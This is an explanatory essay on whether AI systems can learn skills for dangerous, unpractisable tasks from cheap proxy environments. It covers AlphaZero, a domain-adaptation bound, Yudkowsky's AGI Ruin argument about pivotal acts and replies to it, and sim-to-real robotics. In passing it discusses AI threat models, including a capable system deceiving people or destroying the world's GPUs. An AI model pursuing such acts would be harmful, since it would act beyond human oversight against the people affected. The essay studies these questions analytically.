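# Learning dangerous skills from cheap training environments: transfer, sample efficiency and pivotal acts

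## The terms of the question

A computer can play millions of games of Go overnight, but nobody can make a million failed attempts at building a molecular factory, a machine that would assemble products molecule by molecule. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that DeepMind's program AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go against itself in 34 hours, starting from random moves and given only the rules. After eight hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind ran the games on 5,000 specialised chips, or about half a minute of one chip's time per game, and losing a game did no harm. A failed attempt at a molecular factory would use up laboratory time and materials, and a device that worked in the wrong way could be disastrous.

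Can an AI system learn the skill for such a task in a cheap, safe environment and then use it on the task itself? Engineers face a mild form of this problem whenever they train a robot in a simulator. Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the severe form in *AGI ruin* (2022), using nanotechnology as the example. He is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. His essay lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will be lethal.

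### Practice and use

AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from start to outcome, which for AlphaZero is one game. At each turn, a neural network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for every move and a forecast of the result. A search procedure then runs 800 simulations of possible continuations per move and produces better move probabilities than the network's. When the game ends, the program scores it as a win, a draw or a loss. Training adjusts the network so that its forecasts come closer to the real results and its move probabilities closer to those of the search. All this depends on being able to determine the winner from the rules of Go, without a human judge, and to reset the board with almost no effort.

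A system's training distribution is the set of situations it met in training, together with how often it met each one. For AlphaZero, these situations are the positions that came up in its games against itself. A situation is out-of-distribution if it never or almost never came up in training. Rare situations are included because the network learned very little from a position that turned up only twice in 21 million games.

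A proxy environment is a cheap, safe setting that developers use for training in place of the real task. Examples include simulators, games, exams and practice computer networks. The target task is the real one, where attempts are expensive or dangerous. Transfer is improvement on the target task caused by training in the proxy environment. A system that does well on the target task might have done equally well without that training, so evidence of transfer requires a comparison with a system that was not trained in the proxy environment.

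By these definitions, AlphaZero's success at Go involves almost no transfer, because it practiced the same game it was tested on and only the opponent changed.

### Three kinds of distance

Practice can differ from the target task in several ways, and success across one kind of distance is weak evidence about another.

The target task may belong to a different subject from the training tasks. AlphaZero's algorithm and network design worked for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but the skill learned in one game did not transfer to the others. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and a chess network cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. This is an extreme case because the chess network takes in an 8-by-8 board with 119 layers of information and the Go network a 19-by-19 board with 17, so neither can take the other's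 positions as input. A language model receives every subject as text and does not face this barrier, so the failure of chess networks at Go should be only weak evidence against transfer between subjects in language models.

The target task may instead be in the same subject but harder, as when a system that practised on school mathematics gets a research problem. The format and the standard of correctness stay the same, but a hard problem may need a long chain of steps, or an idea that no easy problem required.

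The remaining distance is between a simulator and the physical world. Every simulator leaves something out, such as friction, wear or poor lighting, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) may come to rely on something the simulator got wrong. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance on physical equipment the sim-to-real gap. Physical tasks are hard for current systems in any case. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that robots succeed at 12 per cent of real household tasks, while scores on software tasks have risen sharply. That figure alone does not measure the sim-to-real gap, because doing so requires comparing it with the same robots' score in simulation.

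These distances can add up. Someone who trained a system on chemistry exams and then asked it for a working molecular factory would cross all of them at once.

### Two meanings of sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how few examples or episodes a system needs to reach a given level of skill. People use the term for both the number of examples used in all earlier training and the number the system needs in a new domain after that training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, distinguished the two. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, but once trained it could often pick up a task from a single example or an instruction alone, which is closer to how people learn.

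Language models are far less sample-efficient than people if their earlier training is counted. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites 1.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) as a generous upper estimate of the language a person meets in ten years. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3 70B model trained on over 15 trillion tokens, more than ten thousand times as many. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives a much lower human figure, under 100 million words by the age of thirteen, which would make the ratio larger.

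The gap is narrower in a new domain. Language models adapt to their context, the text they are given at the time of use, far more efficiently than they learned during training, though Lee and colleagues judge that they remain well behind people. Games with unfamiliar rules allow a direct comparison. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), human players followed a poor episode with a new personal best 33 per cent of the time, and AI agents did so 22 per cent of the time. The human figure comes from the three best players, so it somewhat overstates human performance.

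The two quantities can change independently. Lee and colleagues trained models of nearly equal size and had some of them process each stretch of text again before moving on, a step they call sleep. On code unlike the training data, models that made two or four passes predicted as well as the ordinary model did with 2.10 or 2.39 times as much context, respectively. Their earlier training had used the same number of examples as the ordinary model's, but more computation.

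Earlier training can also reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn something new. *Nothing from Something* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers kept the number zero out of a model's training examples and then mixed in a few that contained it. A model with previous language training and an untrained one both improved sharply, but the untrained model consistently needed more of the new examples to do so.

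For a task that nobody can practise, the limit is the number of examples from the new domain. Developers can train a system on trillions of tokens of text or millions of simulated episodes, but they cannot give it a thousand attempts at the real task. A system that learned very inefficiently at the start might still master such a task with few attempts, so the ten-thousandfold ratio alone does not show that AI could never do so.

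*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* warns of the opposite mistake. A model that succeeds after two examples may have learned something new, or it may have recognised a task from its training. The paper treats these as ends of a spectrum. The ability to translate must come from training, whereas the ability to use an invented word in a sentence is probably learned from the examples. When a model has trained on trillions of tokens, it is hard to know how far outside the training distribution a given test lies. Recognition would still be useful if the training text contained the target task, but the text can contain at most the parts of a machine that nobody has built.

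### What "weak-to-strong" can mean

The phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" also needs care. In the research literature, it refers to a stronger model learning from a weaker teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the students outperformed their teachers. The student starts out more capable than the teacher, so the labels only have to draw out what it already knows rather than teach it new skills.

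Burns and colleagues use a separate term, easy-to-hard generalization, for training a model on easy problems to prepare it for hard ones. The teacher labels the easy problems reliably but provides no labels for problems that are too hard for it.

The molecular factory raises the question of whether a safe level of ability can carry over to a dangerous task. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of Yudkowsky's essay, describes the hope of being able to "entrain a safe level of ability on a safe environment" and then use that ability to save the world, and says no one knows of a case where this would work. The task in question is a pivotal act, a single feat done with AI that prevents anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world.

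Good results with weak teachers barely help answer this question, because the model already had the ability before the weak teacher trained it. Results about easy and hard problems are more relevant. But a model that gets a hard mathematics problem wrong can try again, and the problem's difficulty doesn't indicate how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### A bound on what practice can guarantee

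Learning theory offers a way to put the distance between practice and use into numbers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied systems that sort inputs into two classes. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users, the source domain, and then has to work for a new user, the target domain. A domain in their sense is a distribution of inputs together with the rule that gives the correct label for each input. Leaving aside the error that comes from working with finite samples, the bound for any sorting rule h that the system could learn is:

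εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the target error, the share of the new user's mail that the filter gets wrong. The first term on the right, εₛ(h), is the filter's error on the source mail.

The middle term measures how much the two distributions differ. Any two rules that the system could learn disagree on some fraction of source mail and some fraction of target mail. The quantity d is twice the largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules. A difference between the domains therefore adds nothing to d if it doesn't affect how often any two rules disagree.

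The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single rule can achieve.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h\*. On the target mail, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½ d, by the definition of d. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

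Suppose the filter gets 2 per cent of the source mail wrong, half the difference between the distributions is 0.30, and the best joint rule has a combined error of 0.05. Then the target error is at most

0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37

or 37 per cent. Another ten million messages from the old users might bring the source error down to zero, and the bound would still stand at 0.35. More cheap practice shrinks only the first term.

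To reduce the middle term, developers have to make the practice resemble the target more closely. An experiment in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* suggests how much this can matter. A small model, trained on 100 million tokens with a small targeted addition to the data, scored 78.9 per cent on one narrow grammatical test where Llama-3 70B scored 49.6 per cent. If λ is large because the old and new users disagree about what spam is, no amount of practice will help, since no single rule suits both. A simulator with false physics can have the same defect, since the right action inside it may be wrong outside.

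The bound is an upper limit, so a large value means only that good results in training guarantee little, not that the system will fail. A filter with a bound of 37 per cent may get just 3 per cent of the new mail wrong, because d comes from the worst pair of rules, and the rule the system learned may be far from that pair. The theorem also covers only two-way sorting of inputs that arrive independently of one another, whereas an agent's actions change what it meets next, and one early mistake can lead to situations its training never covered. The bound can therefore guide thinking about robots or hacking agents, but its numbers are not forecasts for them.

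The middle term can also be hard to estimate in practice. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the difference between two domains without labels, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse the classifier does, the closer the domains are. This method needs many target inputs. A new email user supplies enough within days, but nobody has any for a machine that hasn't been built, so its designers would have to guess at the middle term.

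## The argument that some skills cannot be learned by practice

Even without a single example of the finished machine, one can ask what kind of system would be able to design it. Yudkowsky answers in point 11 of his list. In MIRI's edition the reasoning takes up one sentence, which comes apart into two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can afford to fail at building nanotechnology a million times.
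2. A system that does not generalize far beyond its training needs roughly that much practice at a task before it can do it.
3. So a system that can build nanotechnology generalizes far beyond its training.

The conclusion describes what a successful system would have to be like and doesn't predict that anyone will build one, so a reader who thinks molecular factories are physically impossible could accept all three lines of the argument. Yudkowsky, however, expects such systems to be built. The rest of point 11 is about their safety, because their good behaviour would have to generalise as far beyond training as their skill.

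The first premise might hold for reasons other than expense. Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. Nobody gets a thousand failed tries at that, he writes, because people would notice. Unlike a lost game of Go, a failed attempt changes the situation for the next one.

The second premise is the weaker of the two. Yudkowsky does not derive the figure of a million, though game-playing programs such as AlphaZero needed practice on that scale. How much practice a learner needs depends on how much it learns from each attempt. Yudkowsky states the limit in point 1 of the list, where he says that one bit of information can rule out at most half of the probability assigned to the remaining hypotheses. An attempt that only succeeds or fails yields at most one bit on average, so twenty such attempts could in principle identify the right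 design among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, candidates.

To do that well, the learner would have to choose every test so that success and failure were equally likely, which requires a good list of candidates and a good idea of how likely each is to succeed. For an ignorant learner, the odds on most attempts are far from even. A failure that was 99.9 per cent certain in advance yields log₂(1/0.999), or about 0.0014 bits. A learner that can't tell an informative attempt from a hopeless one might therefore need a million failures. A learner that can tell them apart must have learned to do so somewhere other than the target task, and this is the part of the second premise that still holds.

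*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records eight team members' views of Yudkowsky's list. Their comments on point 11 range from agreement to "mostly disagree". One member accepted that many important tasks will never get millions of safe training runs, but disliked the framing in terms of pivotal acts. Another thought that debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, could do what Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to do, if researchers could also inspect the systems' inner workings. Neither comment disputes the first premise.

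### Red cars and blue cars

If a system generalizes far, its developers may not be able to choose which problems it learns to solve. In point 8, Yudkowsky argues that the algorithms training finds most easily for problems people want solved also work on problems they would rather leave unsolved. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because any algorithm that can drive a red car can also drive a blue one. A developer could add a filter that refuses to start a blue car, but the system would still have the skill to drive it. The DeepMind team listed point 8 among those its members agreed with most.

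The example is convincing because no sensible rule for driving depends on the colour of the car. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, a change of colour adds nothing to the difference between the two domains. Chess and Go are a counterexample to any stronger reading of point 8, since a network that plays superb chess has no skill at Go. How widely the point applies therefore depends on what two tasks have in common. Designing a molecular machine and deceiving a laboratory technician seem to have much less in common than driving a red car and driving a blue one, so Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that the same machinery does both.

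### Shallow and deep thought

Richard Ngo, who was then working on AI governance, discussed that reason with Yudkowsky in an online conversation published in February 2022. Ngo began by asking about GPT-3. Yudkowsky thought AI had mastered a kind of thinking shallower than any person's, and could soon do more of it than the whole human species. GPT-3 could rearrange sentences about economics into plausible new paragraphs, but he thought this had as little to do with scientific talent as a calculator's perfect arithmetic does.

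Yudkowsky never defined depth, but he said that scientific work has some very shallow steps, many of medium depth and occasional very deep ones, and that it fails if any kind is missing. When Ngo asked which steps inventing nanotechnology would take, Yudkowsky kept his answer vague on purpose, to avoid helping AI developers. He listed discarding generalizations that governed one's earlier answers and even one's earlier questions, finding new ways to represent a problem, and working out which questions to ask and how to answer them. He added a requirement that also appears in point 11, that the system do all this in unfamiliar domains where developers could not train it directly because a billion simulated examples would cost too much.

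These steps also fill a gap in the argument for point 8. Yudkowsky asked why a system with such powers would not notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself. If the system's ability to ask new questions is general, it could ask them about humans and itself as well as about molecules.

Ngo suggested that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does only a small part of the work of developing nanotechnology, since it cannot generate new abstract concepts of the necessary power. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that AlphaFold lacks the concepts themselves, the machinery to invent them and the machinery to use them. He expected a finished science of nanotechnology to resemble Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* with its errors corrected, full of equations and other concepts that nobody has yet thought of.

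Ngo wondered whether engineers really need such concepts before they build. A car has thousands of parts, and he doubted that the deep principles of engines mattered much to building the earliest ones. Yudkowsky replied that steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat. But Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Newcomen could tinker, though, because a bad engine wasted only some time and metal. The example suggests that practice can replace theory where failure does little damage, which leaves Yudkowsky's case about nanotechnology largely unchanged.

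The larger difficulty is that nobody can measure in advance how deep a task is. Yudkowsky conceded that when AI does something unexpectedly early, this is partly because the task was shallower than people had thought. Many had expected Go to require deep thought. He thought AlphaGo did think more deeply than Deep Blue, the chess program, but less deeply than observers such as Douglas Hofstadter had predicted. Driving proved deeper than expected, because shallow techniques struggled with the last 0.1 per cent of road conditions. Given these misjudgements, calling a task "deep" may mean only that it has not yet been automated. His list of steps makes it plausible that nanotechnology is a deep task, but he is judging a science that does not exist.

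Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on where the boundary lies. Ngo expected AI to become better at research than a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence before it became AGI. Such a person already has the general intelligence that Yudkowsky says chimpanzees lack, and has nearly the same brain as Einstein. Ngo argued that it would be odd if narrow AI surpassed this person but stalled before reaching Einstein's level. Yudkowsky suspected it would stall below both, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

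### Where the missing examples could come from

Ngo found much of this persuasive, but he expected people to get more and more work out of narrow systems. He proposed that if there were too few simulations to learn from, developers could train a second narrow system to help supply them. Yudkowsky replied that the second system would run into the same shortage, because it would have to learn from realistic samples before it could generate them. Developers lack those samples because real tests are expensive and simulations are even more expensive.

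Information theory supports him up to a point. Suppose a generator's only information about a material comes from fifty laboratory measurements. It can produce a billion artificial measurements, but they will contain no more information about the material than the original fifty. If the generator has learned something wrong, its output will repeat the error, and a system trained on that output will learn it too.

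AlphaZero seems to be an exception, because it made all its own training games. It could do so because it had the exact rules of Go, which made each game a true sample of the target task. Self-play used computation to turn the information in the rules into skill, without adding any information about Go. Yudkowsky's answer therefore holds only where developers lack an accurate simulator that is practical to run.

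Molecules are a middle case. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons very well, but solving them for large structures takes a lot of computation. Ngo's proposal is somewhat plausible here, because a second system could learn from exact calculations on small structures, which take a manageable amount of computation, and then quickly approximate the answers for larger ones. Its accuracy on structures unlike any in its training would again depend on generalization, but that may be a much smaller step than going from no knowledge of chemistry to a working factory.

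AlphaFold worked somewhat like this. It learned from protein structures measured in laboratories, and it now predicts structures that nobody has measured. Yudkowsky recalls in the list that critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. That objection lost most of its force once a narrow system could predict protein structures. His view that AlphaFold does only a small part of the work is therefore in tension with how difficult people once expected that step to be. Other steps, such as getting the parts of a machine to assemble in the right places, may have no comparable measurements to learn from.

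### Large projects made of small tasks

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, answered Yudkowsky in June 2022 with a numbered list of disagreements. The eighth is that generalization is subtler than Yudkowsky allows. Yudkowsky's point 11 divides systems into those that generalize far and those that do not, but a system may generalize far in one respect and not at all in another. For example, it might apply a rule of inference correctly in a proof ten times longer than any it has seen, yet fail when somebody changes the notation. A system can also keep learning by trial and error after deployment, in which case its training has not really ended when the new task begins.

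Christiano's fifteenth disagreement is about nanotechnology. He expects early transformative systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine their skills in large collaborative projects. Ngo had defended a similar view in the earlier conversations. According to MIRI's overview of them, he hoped for agents that earn rewards on bounded tasks, and expected narrow AI to outdo people at many types of scientific research.

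This reply accepts the first premise, since nobody will build a million molecular factories. It disputes the second, which assumes that the system must practise the whole task. A system could still practise a million times at predicting how a molecule binds, writing control software or finding the error in a calculation. A project can be new as a whole even if every step is close to something the system has practised.

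For that to work, the project has to divide into parts that people or machines can practise separately. Yudkowsky's account of science implies that some projects don't, since a deep step such as inventing the right concept offers no quick feedback and has no stock of examples. Ngo answered that people will do whatever AI cannot. That would keep a project moving if people can take the missing step, as they could in every science so far. Yudkowsky accepted that people would fill gaps, but concluded that AI short of AGI would then bring only marginally new things, each resting on one ability that people lack, and never a wholly new thing that needs many such abilities at once.

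Someone also has to be able to judge the parts before the whole exists. The arithmetic of large projects shows how much depends on this. Take a design with 200 parts, each of which has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Now add reviewers who find and repair nine errors out of ten. Each part is then right with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the whole design with a probability of

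0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

Reviewers can do this for software, where a test either passes or fails. It is harder with a component for a machine nobody has built, because the component's specification may be wrong. Errors from a shared misunderstanding are also not independent, and even good reviews of separate parts will miss them. Christiano's reply is convincing for projects that resemble existing engineering, but less so when more of the risk lies in how the parts fit together.

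### What far generalization requires

Yudkowsky and Ngo argued from examples, but Richens and Everitt (2024) use mathematics to study what a system must know to cope with changed conditions. Their paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describes an environment as a set of variables that influence one another. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its score, or utility, depends on the decision and the variables. A causal model of the environment records which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so it also predicts the effects of intervening to change one of them.

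Richens and Everitt consider two simple kinds of change. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with some function of that value, such as by fixing a temperature at 20 degrees or raising it by 5. A mixture applies one of several interventions, each with a stated probability. The agent observes which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

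They prove that if an agent has low regret under all such mixtures, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of every variable that influences the utility. For small δ, the errors in this model grow in proportion to δ, and they are zero for a perfect agent. The approximate model may omit very weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones in which some variable happens to make no difference to the expected utility. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find good decisions under these changes.

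The proof extracts the model by watching where the agent changes its mind. Suppose the agent chooses between options X and Y. Under one intervention X is better by an amount a, and under another Y is better by an amount b. If the first intervention occurs with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, the agent should switch at the point where

p·a = (1 − p)·b

which gives p = b/(a + b). An observer who sees the switch at p = 0.25 can conclude that a is three times b, without ever seeing a utility. Enough switching points, for enough mixtures, fix the whole graph and all its probabilities.

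Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. The doctor has to judge their risks correctly from the start and may not experiment with random decisions. To do this reliably for any treatment, the doctor has to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A memorised table linking symptoms to risks would fail if a treatment suppressed a symptom but not the disease.

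This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that far generalization requires more than many memorised patterns. It supports point 11 less than it might seem to, because the agent in the theorem must cope with interventions on every variable in its environment. A nanotechnology project has to cope with one new situation, and a partial model might be enough for that. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would reveal less causal knowledge. They also cite a finding that AlphaFold, though accurate, did not improve understanding of the biochemistry behind protein folding. A system can evidently perform well on a narrow range of inputs without a causal model that anyone can use.

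The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such a model. If two quantities always rise together in a set of records, either could be causing the other, and a system with only those records cannot learn which, no matter how many it has. The theorem leaves open whether a system that designs molecules would notice people, because the model the theorem guarantees covers only the variables that influence the utility. Those variables are temperatures and concentrations if the utility depends on a reaction in a sealed chamber, but they include many people if it depends on finding every GPU in the world.

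A further assumption matters for anything that acts. In the theorem, the agent's decision has no effect on the environment through which the utility arises, as when a program labels an image. Richens and Everitt expect that they could lift this restriction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, took up agents whose actions do change what happens next. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, and for each goal it reaches at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible chance of success. From its choices alone, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

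√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent with goals of up to 51 steps and an event with P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. An agent with only half the best possible chance of success must still know the probability to within about 0.14. The guarantee is much looser in relative terms for rare events. With P = 0.001, the perfect agent's error bound is 0.0063, more than six times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be excellent at long tasks without accurately estimating the probability of a rare disaster.

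Richens and colleagues proved, however, that an agent can be optimal at one-step goals while its choices reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. This matters for Christiano's proposal because a system that does well on very short tasks may know little about how the world changes from one step to the next. Whoever combines the results, whether a person or another system, would need that knowledge. But what Christiano calls short feedback can still cover many steps, so the proof does not show that his small tasks would produce such systems.

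Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. The second assumption rules out irreversible failure, which is what makes some tasks impossible to practise. They also conclude that an agent has no guarantee of success at long tasks in a domain whose behaviour nobody can learn in advance, and will have to learn on the spot, at whatever speed the real world allows. This conclusion is close to Yudkowsky's premise about practice, but it doesn't include his figure of a million.

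*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the assumptions, requiring only low average regret over a set of tests. Its results also cover agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. A system that gets top scores in a proxy environment, such as a simulator without wear, must therefore have learned everything in the simulator that affects the score, but it need not have learned anything about wear.

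### The prediction about mathematics

Ngo made one testable prediction, which was that shallow methods would succeed at mathematics as they had at Go. He thought this would require new techniques, but a smaller change than the one from chess programs to Go programs. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics seemed shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and noted that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. Language models have since become very strong at mathematics, which supports Ngo's prediction that AI would succeed but doesn't settle whether the methods are shallow.

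Yudkowsky also said he would be astonished if keeping up with the most advanced human mathematics turned out to be harder than developing nanotechnology. He would be about equally astonished if a system built nanotechnology by thinking trillions of thoughts too shallow for it to notice humans. Both men expected mathematics to come first, so a machine that can prove difficult theorems but cannot design a molecular factory is not evidence against his view.

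Writing scientific papers would be a closer test. Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not start producing sound and correct papers, and he thought much the same of a GPT-5 that was simply a larger GPT-3. If people managed it within five years by cleverly combining shallow systems, his first guess would be that the combination had become deep. That guess makes his view hard to refute, because it lets him count a success as depth afterward. He admitted that he could not absolutely rule out an alternative, a skilled scientist that has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. A deep system and a fast, shallow one would publish the same papers, so telling them apart would require evidence about what the system models, including whether it models people.

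## Robots trained in simulation

Robots offer the clearest cases of easy practice for a task that is hard to practise directly. A robot that learns by trial and error on real objects takes up an operator's time, wears out its parts and can be dangerous, and it fails most often at the start. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that enlarging a pulley in the wrist of OpenAI's robot hand made its tendon last more than three times as long. A simulated hand never wears out, and thousands of copies can practise at once.

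### From the simulator to the machine

A physics simulator is a program that stores the position and speed of every object and uses the robot's motor commands to calculate where everything will be a moment later. The policy reads the simulated sensors, sends commands and learns from the reward by ordinary RL. If developers copy the policy onto a real robot without further work, it often fails because of the sim-to-real gap, meaning the differences between the simulation and the real world.

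One remedy is domain randomization, which changes the simulator's settings from one episode to the next. Suppose engineers know the friction between a rubber fingertip and a plastic cube only to within a factor of two. A policy trained at one guessed value may learn a grip that works only at that value. If the simulator instead draws the friction, the cube's mass and the motor delay at random from plausible ranges in each episode, the policy has to work across those ranges to earn a high average reward. The real robot may then fall inside the training distribution, although the policy may grip harder or move more slowly than the real cube requires.

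Engineers can also adjust the simulator to match a real robot. They send the same commands to the real and simulated robots, compare the movements, and adjust the simulator until the two match as closely as possible. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with a single recorded movement of a robot arm in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*. They tuned the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated tool stayed within about 2 centimetres of the real tool's path.

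Finally, the policy can keep learning on the real robot. Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *WCM*, trained robot policies on 100 human-guided demonstrations per task and then ran eight rounds of 50 real attempts, in which people stepped in to correct failures. With their best method, one policy's successes in 50 attempts rose from 25 to 44 at picking up a carrot and from 4 to 33 at cleaning a stovetop. They set limits on the hardware so that a bad attempt would not damage the arm. This fine-tuning is the most direct way to close the gap, but it takes hundreds of real attempts, so it is the first method to become unavailable when a failure would be disastrous.

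The gap between simulation and reality is easier to close when the simulator has the physics right and only the robot's observations differ. In *Learning to Undo*, Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang (2026) look for a function that translates each observation in the target task into the one the policy would have received in training. They run the same random sequences of actions in both environments and adjust the function until the statistics of the translated observations match. The trained policy can then act on the translated observations. In tests on simulated control tasks and Atari games, this often gave near-optimal results with about a tenth of the target samples that learning from scratch needed, and without any reward from the target. However, the method requires random actions in the target environment, which makes it unsuitable for dangerous machines.

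### A cube, a drone and a plasma

OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube while holding it. Ordinary software computed which faces to turn, so the hand only had to learn to sense the cube, flip it to bring a new face to the top and rotate that face by 90 degrees. At first the simulated fingers moved visibly differently from the real ones, because the outer two joints of a real finger bend together in a way the simulator did not reproduce. Akkaya and colleagues added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger and fitted them to recordings of the real hand, which improved performance significantly. The policy therefore relied on data from the real hand, even though it trained only in simulation.

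Training widened the ranges of the randomized settings as the policy improved, and it used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in all. No single way of moving suits every cube and hand in those ranges, but the policy's network had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs that the policy adapted during use. For example, a few pushes are enough to detect that a cube turns stiffly. Some of the learning therefore took place on the target task, over seconds, using an ability to adapt that the policy had acquired in simulation.

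OpenAI reported that the hand solved 60 per cent of scrambles that took 15 rotations to undo, but only 20 per cent of the hardest ones, which took 26. If every rotation within each group had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 97 per cent for the first group and 94 per cent for the second, so a small failure rate per rotation would be enough to make the hand fail at most of the hardest scrambles.

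The drone Swift raced against three human champions on a real course. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained its policy in simulation, rewarding it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Training in simulation alone gave poor results on the real drone because it did not respond quite as the simulated one did and its position estimates were noisy.

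To correct both errors, Kaufmann and colleagues let a simulation-trained policy fly the real course while external cameras tracked the drone precisely. The policy steered using this tracking, so it could fly before the problem with the onboard sensors was solved. The recordings showed how far the drone's movements differed from the simulator's predictions and how far off its own position estimates were. They added models of both errors to the simulator and trained the policy further there. They describe the amount of flight data as small.

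Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also flew the fastest race, by half a second. The comparison was not entirely even. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take about 220, but its camera delivered only a quarter as many images per second as theirs. Its skill was also narrow. Unlike human pilots, Swift could be defeated by a change of lighting, because it relied on the course looking as it had during training, and it had never learned to recover from a crash.

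The third system controlled a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel used in nuclear fusion research. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave and colleagues (2022) trained a network in simulation to control all 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne. The network adjusted the coils 10,000 times a second and worked on the real machine without further training. It held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. Physicists know the equations for the magnetic fields well, but the simulator modelled the inside of the plasma more crudely. Degrave and colleagues varied the uncertain plasma settings during training and steered the network away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly.

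### Robots that follow instructions

Each of these policies was trained for one job on one machine. Developers now want robots that can do whatever a person asks, and many use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models are first trained on images, text and recordings of real robots. They usually need more training for a particular job, which costs less in simulation than on real robots.

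Fei and colleagues tested how much of that training carries over. They trained π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, to pick up objects and put them down by imitating 16,800 flawless simulated demonstrations generated by a program. For comparison, they trained another copy on 50 real demonstrations, all with a carrot. They then trained both copies further with RL in the simulator.

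| Training | Success in the simulator | Real carrot | Real banana | Real pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,800 simulated demonstrations | 47.0% | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| The same, then simulated RL | 91.9% | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 real demonstrations | 6.9% | 13 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| The same, then simulated RL | 73.5% | 11 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

The copy trained only to imitate simulated demonstrations grasped no real objects, but adding RL in simulation raised its success to 20 in 75. Fei and colleagues suggest that training for reward generalizes better than imitating an expert. Another possible reason is that flawless demonstrations never show what to do when the gripper is a centimetre off, whereas a policy that practises makes such mistakes and learns to recover. RL also roughly doubled the amount of simulated data, which could have contributed, and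 the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

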